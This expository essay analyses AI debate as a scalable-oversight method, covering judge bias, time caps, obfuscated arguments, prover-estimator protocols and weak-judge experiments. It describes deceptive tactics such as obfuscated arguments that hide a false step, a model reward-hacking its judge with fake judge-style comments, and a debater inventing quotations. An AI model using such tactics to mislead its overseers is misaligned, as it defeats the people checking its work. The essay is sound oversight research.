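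The reading experiments used questions that were likely to mislead people in the same way. On many of them, a majority of five hurried readers had already picked the wrong option. Some of those majorities were probably bad luck, because new judges choosing between two options were right about 70% of the time on such questions. But three judges answered each question in each condition, so one could count from the data how often all three were wrong. If all questions were alike and judges erred independently 30% of the time, all three would be wrong on 2.7% of questions. In the example with misleading questions, all three would be wrong on 6%.

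*Can we trust the judge*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, recommends studying debate judges with signal detection theory, a statistical method that separates how well people can tell two things apart from how strongly they lean towards one answer. Two groups of judges could be equally accurate for different reasons, and a vote would help far more if their errors came from noise than if they came from a lean towards one answer.

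Choosing better judges could reduce shared bias. Irving and colleagues suggest giving more weight to people who judge well, and note that cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted belief bias in earlier research. Schubert and colleagues' data support this. Their participants took the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Scores correlated with accuracy at 0.59 when logic and belief clashed, but at only 0.22 when they agreed.

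Copying an AI judge would be an easy way to get more votes, but the copies' votes might be even less independent than people's. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems' outputs can be more correlated than people's because the systems share weights, data and training.

### Errors over a long debate

A debate can require many small judgements, so an error rate that is tolerable for a single judgement may be too high for the whole debate. If a judge is right at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, the probability of getting k steps right is pᵏ. The prime debate took ten additions and one test. A judge who is right 99% of the time completes all eleven steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, and a judge who is right 90% of the time does so about 31% of the time.

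The judge who follows only three statements at a time has a much longer task, with 98 sets to check in a debate of 100 statements. At 99% accuracy per set, the judge gets them all right 37% of the time. At 90%, the chance is about one in 30,000. In practice some mistakes would not affect the verdict, so these figures can understate the chance of reaching the right one.

Voting at each step would greatly reduce mistakes if the judges' errors were independent. A majority of eleven judges, each right 90% of the time, errs on about three sets in 10,000, so it has a 97% chance of getting all 98 right. Voting on all 98 sets would take 1,078 judgements, or 27 hours of human time at 90 seconds each.

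These calculations assume that errors occur at random, but a debater who knows the judge's weaknesses can exploit them. The earlier debate over the number of primes up to 1,024 ended with Alice claiming that 1,001 is prime. Suppose the judge believes this, as many people might on seeing the number, but is right about the other 1,023 numbers, and so is right 99.9% of the time on a number picked at random. Alice can still win every debate with her false total of 173 by always placing the extra prime in the half that contains 1,001. All her other figures are true, so Bob gains nothing by disputing them. A vote would not help if the other judges held the same belief.

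Bob could still win if the rules let him add that 1,001 is 7 × 143 and the judge checked the multiplication. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate could remove the bias of a judge who is willing to adjust. It could also amplify the bias of a judge who welcomes whatever confirms it, and the best strategy for a debater might then be quite malicious. Irving and colleagues similarly expect skilled debaters to try to influence belief bias, which they think helps if the bias is easier to reduce than to increase, and hurts otherwise.

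Geoffrey Irving returned to the problem in a 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. His version of the human-judgement oracle is partly random, so the same question can get different answers. Repeating the question enough times reveals the most common answer. If that answer is wrong, the protocol has to find other questions that avoid the error.

The post considers the assumption that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. But that fraction depends on where the questions come from. People may be right about nearly all the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters concentrate on the strange ones where people fail. In the prime example, ε is 1/1,024 for numbers picked at random, but every debate ends on 1,001, the number people get wrong.

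Irving's proposed repair lets Bob overwrite the person's answers on a fraction ε of questions, so Alice can win only with an argument that survives that many errors. This would defeat the trick with 1,001. It would also let Bob defeat the true count of 172, by denying that one of the primes is prime. An honest Alice would have to leave some margin for error, for example by claiming that there are at least 171.

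A commenter on the post asks how anyone could measure ε for questions without known answers. One reply is that spending more, for instance on teams with more expertise and time, can sometimes produce more accurate answers. Experiments with time caps could help by giving the same questions to hurried and unhurried judges. The difference between their answers would help estimate how many errors come from haste, but it would miss errors that people make however long they take.

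### Hurried overseers

People who supervise AI systems will also be short of time and subject to biases, so a judge with a time cap may be a better model of them than an algorithm that never errs. Irving and colleagues expected that people would not have enough time to judge every debate, so they proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. They note elsewhere that a model trained on people's answers can remove random errors but cannot otherwise go beyond its training data. The model could therefore remove random errors from hurried verdicts, but it would learn any bias the judges share.

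Debaters' tendency to seek out a judge's weak spots has a counterpart in practice. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* is about having AI agents do safety research that people would then review. Training rewards work that passes review, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper's forum version adds that debate may not solve this, because it has no good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence.

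A capped judge is a realistic model of practice, though, only if the time limit is realistic. A reviewer deciding whether an AI system is safe to release could reasonably take days instead of 90 seconds. The writers in the single-turn experiment also had no chance to practise against the same judge thousands of times. If debate fails with capped judges, that is a reason to worry about hurried human supervision, but it is not evidence against Theorem 1, which does not cover judges who err.

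## What must the debaters be able to do, and could they do it in these experiments?

Theorem 1 assumes that the debater who is right always finds the winning reply. If Bob had picked a half at random at each of the ten splits in the prime debate, he would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending at 1,001 and exposing Alice's false total. So when a debate before a time-limited judge fails, the debaters may be at fault.

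The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates this with Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted state laws in which a few key phrases gave him great power. The legislators who passed the laws did not notice. To judge such a law, a reader needs help from an opponent who knows as much law as Moses did. The reader then only has to understand the phrase that the opponent points out.

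### What the paid writers could do

The writers in the reading experiments had read the story, so they could check any statement about it in minutes. Parrish and colleagues invited 26 of 112 applicants to a paid test, then hired the 14 who did best. In the two-turn study, two people rated the arguments for a sample of four stories on a scale of 1 to 10. The average rating was above 7, and arguments for the right answer scored higher than arguments for the wrong one.

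These ratings mostly measure how good an argument is on its own, whereas the theorem needs debaters who find the error in the other side's argument. The hiring test for the counter-argument writers came closer to measuring that. One of its three five-point scales rated how well the writer addressed the opposing argument. A counter-argument scored 4 on that scale if it clearly pointed out a deficiency without giving evidence, and 5 if it also gave evidence. The successful applicants averaged 3.9 across the three scales, so they were competent but not at the level of an optimal debater, who would never miss a decisive error.

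One question in the two-turn study was about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some humans. The right answer was that the ship wanted to deliver them unharmed to its masters. In the wrong answer, the masters were bounty hunters. The honest side objected in its counter-argument that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which a judge could check by searching for the word. The other side replied that they were "likely bounty hunters from context clues". The debate ended there. With another turn, the honest side could have asked which sentence supported this, and the judge could have read it.

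The pay also differed from the theorem's zero-sum game, in which one debater's gain equals the other's loss. In the single-turn study, a writer defending the right answer earned $0.10 for each judge who chose it, while a writer defending a wrong answer earned $0.50. If five judges were each right 70% of the time, the honest writer would expect to earn $0.35 per question and the dishonest one $0.75. Parrish and colleagues sensibly paid more for defending wrong answers because lies are harder to defend, but this meant honest writers gained less than dishonest ones from persuading one more judge.

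None of this proves that the debates failed because the writers were weak. Any failed debate could be blamed on weak writers, so that explanation needs separate evidence. An experimenter could give the losing honest arguments to experts with plenty of time and ask whether they can find an error that the writer missed. If they rarely can, the failures are more likely due to the judges or the format.

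### One turn of independent arguments

In the single-turn study, neither writer saw the other's argument. Complexity theory has a class for questions that a judge can settle in this way, called S₂P, with S for "symmetric". Alice submits y and Bob submits z without seeing each other's move, and a polynomial-time judge H reads both. If the answer is yes, some y wins against every possible z:

∃y ∀z. H(q, y, z) = 1

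If the answer is no, some z wins against every possible y:

∃z ∀y. H(q, y, z) = 0

Debating is harder when Alice and Bob write at the same time than when they take turns. Suppose the question is whether a Boolean formula has a shorter equivalent. In an ordinary two-turn debate, Bob sees Alice's formula and needs only one setting of the variables to refute it. If they write at the same time, he needs a list of settings that refutes every shorter formula Alice might submit, and that list might be astronomically long.

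S₂P contains NP and lies within the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, far below PSPACE if the usual conjectures are true. Comparing the single-turn study to S₂P is an interpretation that Parrish and colleagues do not make. The comparison applies only to the order of moves, because stories of one length do not form a complexity class and the human judges were not known to follow a correct rule.

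The two-turn study adds one more move for each side. The counter-argument writers saw both opening arguments but could not answer each other's replies. Read in the same way, this format has four alternating quantifiers, so it stays within the fourth level of the hierarchy. A third or tenth turn would only raise the level. Debate can reach PSPACE only if the number of turns grows with the length of the question.

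But the low level probably does not explain why the arguments failed to help. A yes-or-no question that one quotation can settle needs only a witness, which S₂P allows. The lack of turns matters more when the evidence is scattered through the story, or when one side relies on a claim that the other could have refuted after seeing it.

### An error that neither debater can find

Some problems remain even with more turns and better debaters. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics questions. The dishonest debaters evaded questions and used ambiguous wording, so the researchers required each side to state definite claims and let debaters cross-examine their opponents. They also screened judges for attention and reasoning. A harder problem remained, which they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can often build an argument that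 both sides know contains an error, but neither side knows where the error is.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that it is not prime, but nobody has a practical way to find its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime, and therefore has no factor between 2 and its square root. She splits this range in half and claims that neither half contains a factor. One half does, but Bob does not know which. If he could reliably choose the right half at each split, he could factor the number.

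After about a thousand halvings, one number remains, which the judge can test with a single division. An unlimited Bob would always win, but a Bob who guesses will almost certainly end at a number that is not a factor, so Alice's last claim will be true and the judge will rule for her. The judge has made no mistake, and the debate is short enough for a polynomial-time judge to read.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work in practice, because an honest debater might convince the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. They also give a general recipe for defending a false statement F. Alice picks a statement A that nobody can settle, then claims both that A is true and that if A is true, F is true. In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Exactly one of Alice's claims is therefore false,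 the first if A is false and the second if A is true.

The statement A might be that some uncomputed digit of π is even, though in a real debate Alice would choose something that sounds relevant. She can defend each claim in the same way, with a new unsettled statement. After ten levels she has 1,024 claims, and only one of them is false. Barnes and Christiano thought such an argument could be built for every physics question they studied. A commenter asked whether other experts could have found the flaws, and was told that the team had not tested this systematically.

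Banning long arguments would not help, because honest arguments can be long too. Two of the team's honest argument trees had around 30 claims each with less than half the tree written out. A dishonest opponent can say that such an argument must contain a mistake that is hard to find. A judge who checks a few claims and finds them all true still cannot tell whether the argument is honest or dishonest.

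Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the honest debater has limited computation, the judge can essentially trust only what that debater has the resources to verify. If the debaters run in polynomial time, the set of questions a debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE to MA. In MA, a prover writes one proof of polynomial length, and the verifier checks it using random choices.

Obfuscation probably did not spoil the reading experiments. A 500-character argument is too short to contain a thousand claims, and the honest writer could search the whole story for evidence against each claim the opponent made. But the physics debates show that obfuscation could spoil an experiment with more turns and more expert debaters.

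### Doubly-efficient debate

In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues look for "doubly efficient" debates, in which both the honest debater and the verifier have limited computing time. The honest debater must win even against a liar with unlimited computing time.

The human-judgement oracle takes an l-bit question and returns 0 or 1 in one step. The verifier and both debaters can query it, but the debaters' queries represent the models' learned predictions of what a person would say. Only the verifier's queries require a person. A protocol's efficiency therefore depends on the honest debater's time, the verifier's time and the number of questions the person must answer.

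Suppose settling a question directly takes T steps and S cells of memory, and some of the steps consult the oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove three main results. In the table, O(1) means a number that does not grow with T.

| Setting | Honest debater's time | Verifier's time | Questions for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate by repeated halving | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| With cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
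| With cross-examination, when people's answers vary | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

In the first two settings, the honest debater does little more work than it takes to answer the question. With cross-examination, the person has to judge at most the one step that Bob points to.

The last row covers cases where people disagree. K measures how sensitive the final result is to their answers. If the probability of each answer changes by at most a small amount, the probability of the final result changes by less than K times that amount. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and estimates that three quarters of people would say it has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

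A fixed number of questions can still be very large. With the constants in the paper's protocol and K = 1, the verifier has to check Alice's estimate to within 1/600, using about 20 million answers. At 90 seconds each, that is 57 years of uninterrupted work. These constants come from a proof, and the paper's computer-checked version uses different ones, so a practical design would probably need far fewer answers. But detecting an error of 1/600 still takes a large poll. When opinion is evenly split, just bringing the standard error down to that size takes 90,000 answers.

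The more basic limitation is that Alice has to write out an argument in which a person could judge every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impractical even if T is polynomial. Suppose an AI system reaches an answer in a million steps, and explaining each step to a person takes another million. The full argument has a trillion steps. Alice would need to write only two million if she wrote out her own million steps, let Bob choose one, and then explained only that one.

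This shortcut brings obfuscation back, because Alice can include steps that neither debater can check. The post considers letting Bob test Alice. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice to find a factor. If she claims there is none, he reveals the primes and wins. This works only if Bob can make test questions that look like the real ones and whose answers he knows. He cannot do this for some cryptographic puzzles, so the post does not offer a general solution.

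### Estimates instead of a search

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the debate so that Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into q subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob has rated it too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question that a person can answer.

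For example, suppose Alice's claim is true only if all ten of her subclaims are true. Both debaters know that one is false, but neither knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He therefore gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the whole claim no chance. Alice picks a subclaim and bets that Bob has rated it too low. If a person finds it true, she gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and if it is false, she loses 0.9. She can expect to win nine times out of ten, so her average gain is zero and the obfuscation no longer helps her.

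Alice also wins or loses points along the way, depending on whether she correctly predicts how Bob's estimates will change between rounds. The possible rewards grow each round, so Bob cannot gain by lying early and correcting himself later.

The protocol only works for an honest Alice if her argument is stable, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. When ρ is small, a few doubts about the evidence have little effect on the conclusion. For a claim that requires ten subclaims to all be true, ρ is 10.

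Their main theorem covers a debate with d levels of subclaims. If Alice can answer all the subclaims and her argument is stable, she can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. For any strategy Alice might use, there is also a Bob who can hold her average payoff to at most:

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

Here η is an allowance for error that the designer chooses. Bob's strategy is a circuit with on the order of q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η² gates, each of which may consult Alice's strategy. He therefore needs more computation than Alice, but less than it would take to solve the problem she has hidden. He needs more computation if η is smaller or if there are more subclaims. The factor q × 2^(3q) is about 1,500 for three subclaims and about ten billion for ten.

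This theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure in the proof requires the true answers, so nobody can run it. Training would have to find Bob some other way. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so it does not ensure the right result on each one. An honest Alice may also lose if the only arguments she can find are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

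The July 2026 revision of the 2025 protocol fixes an error in the definition of stability. The definition now uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead of measuring changes in conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and became co-authors.

### Checking a claim at random

In 2026, Li and colleagues simplified the protocol for the same class of problems. They measure sensitivity with fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory, in place of ρ.

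Bob looks at Alice's answers to the subclaims and gives each one a weight, so that every set of errors that would overturn her conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight of all her answers under this condition is ρ. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her errors have a total weight of at least 1 out of ρ, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

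In their example of 99 published papers, Alice's claim is true if at least 50 of them are correct and support it. If the claim is false and she lists 66 papers, she must be wrong about at least 17. Each listed paper then gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. A random check catches her about one time in four. If she lists only 50, each paper gets a weight of 1, and ρ is 50.

The last column of the table gives the number of random checks needed for a 99% chance of catching a false claim, when Bob may pick the same paper twice.

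| Papers Alice lists, out of 99 | Fewest errors if her claim is false | ρ | Chance that one check finds an error | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% | 7 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% | 16 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% | 40 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% | 228 |

In the last case, Bob would do better to check all 50 papers once each.

Judging a paper may itself require dividing it into subclaims. With d levels, one run of the debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, and the person answers one question at the end. Li and colleagues therefore repeat the debate O(ρᵈ log n) times, so the chance of missing a false claim falls at least as fast as a power of 1/n. For ρ = 4 and three levels, one run succeeds with probability at least 1/64, so 293 runs give at least a 99% chance of catching Alice. Checking every final question would require 99³, or 970,299, answers.

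Bob's job is much easier here than in Theorem 1. He has to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion, but he doesn't need to know which are false. For a simple majority vote, an ordinary program that picks papers at random could play his part. Alice still needs to be strong. She has to answer all 99 subclaims at each level, or 297 in a three-level run, and an honest Alice has to answer them correctly.

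The protocol also gives firmer guarantees than prover-estimator debate, since they hold for every question instead of on average, and each side's best strategy is to be honest whatever the other does. However, Alice may not use delicate arguments. Li and colleagues consider this restriction reasonable when each step relies on human judgement, but it rules out long mathematical proofs in which any mistake is fatal.

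They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Suppose every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the final questions are different. To reach the right verdict with probability 1 − ε whatever the person's answers are, Bob and the judge together must ask at least this many questions:

(1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

For ρ = 4, three levels and 99% reliability, the minimum is 63. This holds even if Bob is honest and the judge can see the entire tree of subclaims. A protocol would have to use information about how the person reaches an answer to go lower.

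The bound also counts questions that Bob answers by predicting what a person would say, so it limits the total work of finding an error, and the person might do only a small part of that work. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate can leave the person only one question if the debaters work through the whole tree, but that takes on the order of qᵈ steps, which is usually too many.

### From questions to hours

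Irving and colleagues limited the judge's running time in Theorem 1, but in these later protocols the limited human resource is the number of questions a person has to answer. Debate Query Complexity likewise counts the verifier's lookups. Each oracle answer counts as one step, whether the person giving it needs nine seconds or a week.

The total time a protocol takes depends on how long each question takes as well as on the number of questions. At 90 seconds per question, the 16 checks for a list of 66 papers take 24 minutes, and the 293 runs with three levels take a little over seven hours. If each question requires half a working day (four hours) of reading a scientific paper, the same protocols take 64 and 1,172 hours. A protocol with fewer questions can therefore take more human time if its questions are harder.

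The single-turn reading experiment needed only one answer from each judge, the fewest a debate can require. But the judge had to answer the original question about the whole story, because the debaters had not reduced it to a smaller question. All the difficulty therefore remained in the time the judge needed to answer it.

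## Which ways of limiting a judge come closest to the theory?

A timer limits both how much a judge can read and how long they can think. Hiding most of the evidence limits only the reading, so the judge can think for as long as they like about the little they see.

### Hidden evidence

Irving and colleagues limited only the judge's access to the image in their 2018 experiment with handwritten digits. With six visible pixels, debate raised accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Part of the gain came from a rule that made the liar name a false digit in advance. Without that rule, the liar won if the judge made any mistake, and the honest program won on 74.4% of the images. The 74.4% figure is the fairer comparison with 59.4%, because the judge chose among all ten digits in both cases.

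Random pixels are also an easy baseline to beat. A single program might pick better ones without any opponent, a set-up that debate researchers call consultancy. The LessWrong post *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* compares consultancy with debate. It divides each image into 36 cells and shows the judge four. In consultancy, one program names a digit and picks all four cells to support it. In debate, a second program picks two of the four and works against the first.

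The judge in the main experiment also learned from the cells these programs chose, so it could adapt to their tactics. When it was given the digit the first program had named, it was right 94.4% of the time under consultancy. In two-turn debates it was right 93.3% to 94.1% of the time, depending on the scoring rule, and in four-turn debates 88.3% to 88.9%.

Debate beat consultancy when the judge had trained only on random cells and then stopped learning. Across six sets of images, the first program's answer was right 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points more often with debate. But averaging the judge's verdicts over every possible selection of four cells worked about as well, with debate's accuracy between 4.0 points lower and 1.8 points higher. The post suggests that the opponent mainly kept the first program away from rare selections that fooled the judge.

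The post also gives a reason to doubt that hidden evidence is the right test. A judge with four cells and unlimited computation would not need arguments, because it could work out what each side might say. Arguments help a judge that has the evidence but too little computation to use it, such as the judge in Theorem 1.

Experiments with text have followed the same plan. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) used the QuALITY stories again, but their judges saw only the quotations debaters showed them. Carro and colleagues report that debate outperformed consultancy in the first study. In the second, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. The consultants in these studies had to defend the wrong answer half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the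 human judges' errors in consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) also hid the stories from the judge and trained a model to debate against itself. They wanted a better judge because an earlier AI judge had believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. With a judge whose confidence better matched its accuracy, debate was the only method in which stronger debaters significantly improved the verdicts.

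Hiding the story sets a clearer limit than a timer, because a judge can't get around it by reading faster. But the theory's judge H can look up any part of the question, which these judges could not do. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage. This suggests that some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than checking arguments.

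### Weaker models as judges

A judge that sees the whole question can still be weaker than the debaters if it is a less capable model. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested such judges in 2024 on mathematics, code, logic and questions that include images. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate's gains over consultancy were smaller than in the hidden-text experiments.

Elasky and colleagues' own study uses programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposes a solution, and a second copy of that model, the critic, decides whether to agree. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decides whether the solution is correct. The consultancy condition has no critic.

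The table shows how often each judge could solve the problems alone and how much the critic changed the judge's accuracy. The accuracy figures come from a discussion of the follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). The last two columns come from an earlier version of the post and show the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had checked the claims instead of only summarising them.

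| Task | Debater and judge | Judge solves alone | Change in accuracy, in points | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | +7.6 | 99% | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 59% | +1.3 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 52% | +0.6 | 67% | 53% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | +10.8 | 88% | 91% |
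| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 29% | +10.9 | 100% | 100% |

The two gains below two points were not statistically significant. In those pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it had little to add. Elasky and colleagues use a different main measure, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. On that measure, the three successful pairings gained about 14 to 16 points, although one gain fell to 7 with a simpler prompt.

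One success and one failure from the earlier post show what the judge contributed. In the first, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposed solution rejected only values of s below n, although the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. The critic pointed this out, and the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, confirmed that the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the solution. In the second, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n = 0. The judge replied that the code handled this case separately, but it did not. Theorem 1 rules out this kind of error, and more computation would not necessarily have prevented it.

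A less capable model may therefore know less, misread more or trust others too readily, as well as compute less. Carro and colleagues tested two AI judges that were both initially about 85% accurate. With debates, GPT-5.2 rose to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which the two advisers try to settle their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with the cooperative format, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

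The critic in Elasky and colleagues' study also differs from Bob, because it may agree with the proposer. A commenter on the later post objects that this is closer to an assisted marker than to an adversarial debate, and the researchers agree that it is not adversarial. They also found no benefit from further turns. Where debate helped, judges who saw only the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. The study is good evidence that one checkable objection helps a judge who checks it, but it cannot show whether many turns let a judge go further, as they do in Theorem 1.

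### Limiting how long a model reasons

A language model runs its network once for each token, a word or part of a word, that it writes. A model that reasons in writing before it answers gets an additional run for every token of reasoning. Capping these tokens limits the number of computing steps without changing what the model knows. The model also keeps its access to the whole text, because a transformer, the usual design for such models, can draw on all of it at every step.

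In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what transformers can decide with different amounts of reasoning. The table shows their results for an input of length n and the earlier result for no reasoning.

| Reasoning tokens | What transformers can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰, the questions for circuits of fixed depth whose gates can take majority votes |
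| Proportional to log n | Nothing outside L, the questions that need memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Every pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, and some harder questions |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the questions in P |

The proof of the last row resembles the argument about the careful clerk. A transformer can simulate one step of a Turing machine with each token it writes, so polynomially many tokens are enough to solve any problem in P. Conversely, an ordinary algorithm can compute each token in polynomial time, so a transformer that writes polynomially many tokens can solve only problems in P, the class of questions that Theorem 1's judge can answer alone.

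Merrill and Sabharwal's result depends on a simulation that assumes an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses information from earlier tokens. Each attention unit divides its weight equally among the positions it selects and cannot attend to the current one. The simulation also uses a slightly generalised version of a standard step that rescales the network's internal values, and its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the total length. Under these assumptions, a suitable transformer exists for each problem, but training may not find it. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for polynomially many steps is probably impractical.

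The number of tokens also has to grow with the input. A judge limited to the same 50 tokens for every text falls within the table's second row at best, because log n eventually exceeds 50. Such a judge is no closer to a polynomial-time judge than a person who always gets 90 seconds.

### Experiments with short and long reasoning

No published debate experiment appears to have varied the judge's token budget. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics. Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges whether Alice's answer is correct. The judge's verdicts serve as the training reward. Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments made to look like the judge's own. With Bob, the judge's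 verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when an answer key determined the reward.

In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's reasoning and told it to answer in fewer than fifty words. This judge's verdicts were most reliable when Bob criticised Alice's answer and Alice could reply, less reliable with Bob's criticism alone, and least reliable with neither. With the reply, Alice's accuracy almost matched what the normal judge achieved with only the criticism. The normal judge gained nothing from the reply. This fits the idea that debaters can make up for computation the judge lacks, but comparing one normal judge with one restricted judge cannot show how the effect grows.

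With the restricted judge, Bob regularly invented quotations or claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and without a reply from Alice, the judge often believed him. In early trials with the normal judge, Bob won almost every debate by writing very long criticisms, until the researchers limited them to 150 words. A judge who reasons briefly may be easier to mislead as well as slower to compute.

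Studies without opposing debaters show why a token cap needs testing before anyone relies on it. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compared how accurately 13 small models marked answers with budgets of 10 and 8,192 tokens. Eight models were more accurate with the smaller budget in mathematics, while eight did better with the larger one on general reasoning. For example, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a test of what pronouns refer to rose from 71.4% to 94.6% with the larger budget. The judges were given the reference answer, and their instructions also differed between the two budgets, so the effect of the tokens alone is uncertain.

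*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) varied the reasoning budget from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500, for models that solved problems themselves. Accuracy on competition mathematics peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell, so a limit could improve a judge that would otherwise reason well past the peak. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that models follow a requested budget only loosely, so an experimenter has to stop the reasoning at the limit and record how many tokens the model used.

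*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that a weak model becomes better at monitoring a stronger one when it can compute for longer. The LessWrong post on images accordingly recommends limiting the length of a judge's reasoning in future debate experiments, so that the judge needs the debaters' help.

### A test with longer and longer texts

A test of the analogy with human judges would have to vary the length of the text and fix in advance how the judge's time grows with that length. Suppose the texts have 1,000, 5,000, 25,000 and 125,000 words, and the question is which of two totals is the correct count of some event in the text. The debaters keep halving the disputed range, as in the debate about telephone rings, until they reach a passage of about 40 words.

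The table compares two time budgets. The logarithmic budget gives the judge 20 seconds plus 10 seconds for every halving, and the linear budget gives 60 seconds plus 6 milliseconds for every word. Both give 90 seconds for a 5,000-word text, matching the time limit and text length in the 2022 single-turn experiment. The figures in brackets show how much of the text a judge could read within each budget, assuming a reading speed of 260 words a minute.

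| Length of text | Time to read it all | Halvings | Logarithmic budget | Linear budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 words | 4 minutes | 5 | 70 seconds (30%) | 66 seconds (29%) |
| 5,000 words | 19 minutes | 7 | 90 seconds (8%) | 90 seconds (8%) |
| 25,000 words | 1.6 hours | 10 | 2 minutes (2%) | 3.5 minutes (4%) |
| 125,000 words | 8 hours | 12 | 2 minutes 20 seconds (0.5%) | 13.5 minutes (3%) |

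If each sum takes five seconds and the final passage nine, the longest debate takes the judge 69 seconds, so even the logarithmic budget allows about twice the time needed. The linear budget is closer to Theorem 1, and the logarithmic one to the results on queries and delegation. A pilot would have to compare unaided judges with and without the cap to confirm that it constrains them at every length, and show that judges with a debate rarely run out of time. The experimenters should describe the events in varied words and disable the search function, or an unaided judge could count them with a few keystrokes.

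Counting requires only one reading of the text, so a second set of questions should involve work that grows faster than the text's length. One such question is whether any two passages contradict each other. With 40-word passages, there are 300 pairs to compare in the shortest text and about 4.9 million in the longest. A third set could describe a two-player game and ask who wins with perfect play. The debaters would play it out before the judge, with more turns for longer games. This set comes closest to the problems that make PSPACE so large.

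For the counting questions, a program with the true counts can play both debaters. Bob, the honest debater, then never disputes the wrong half, so his mistakes cannot explain a failure. Alice should be able to hide her error wherever she expects the judge to miss it. Once the judges have passed this easier test, AI debaters can replace the program. Both sides should get the same reward for a win.

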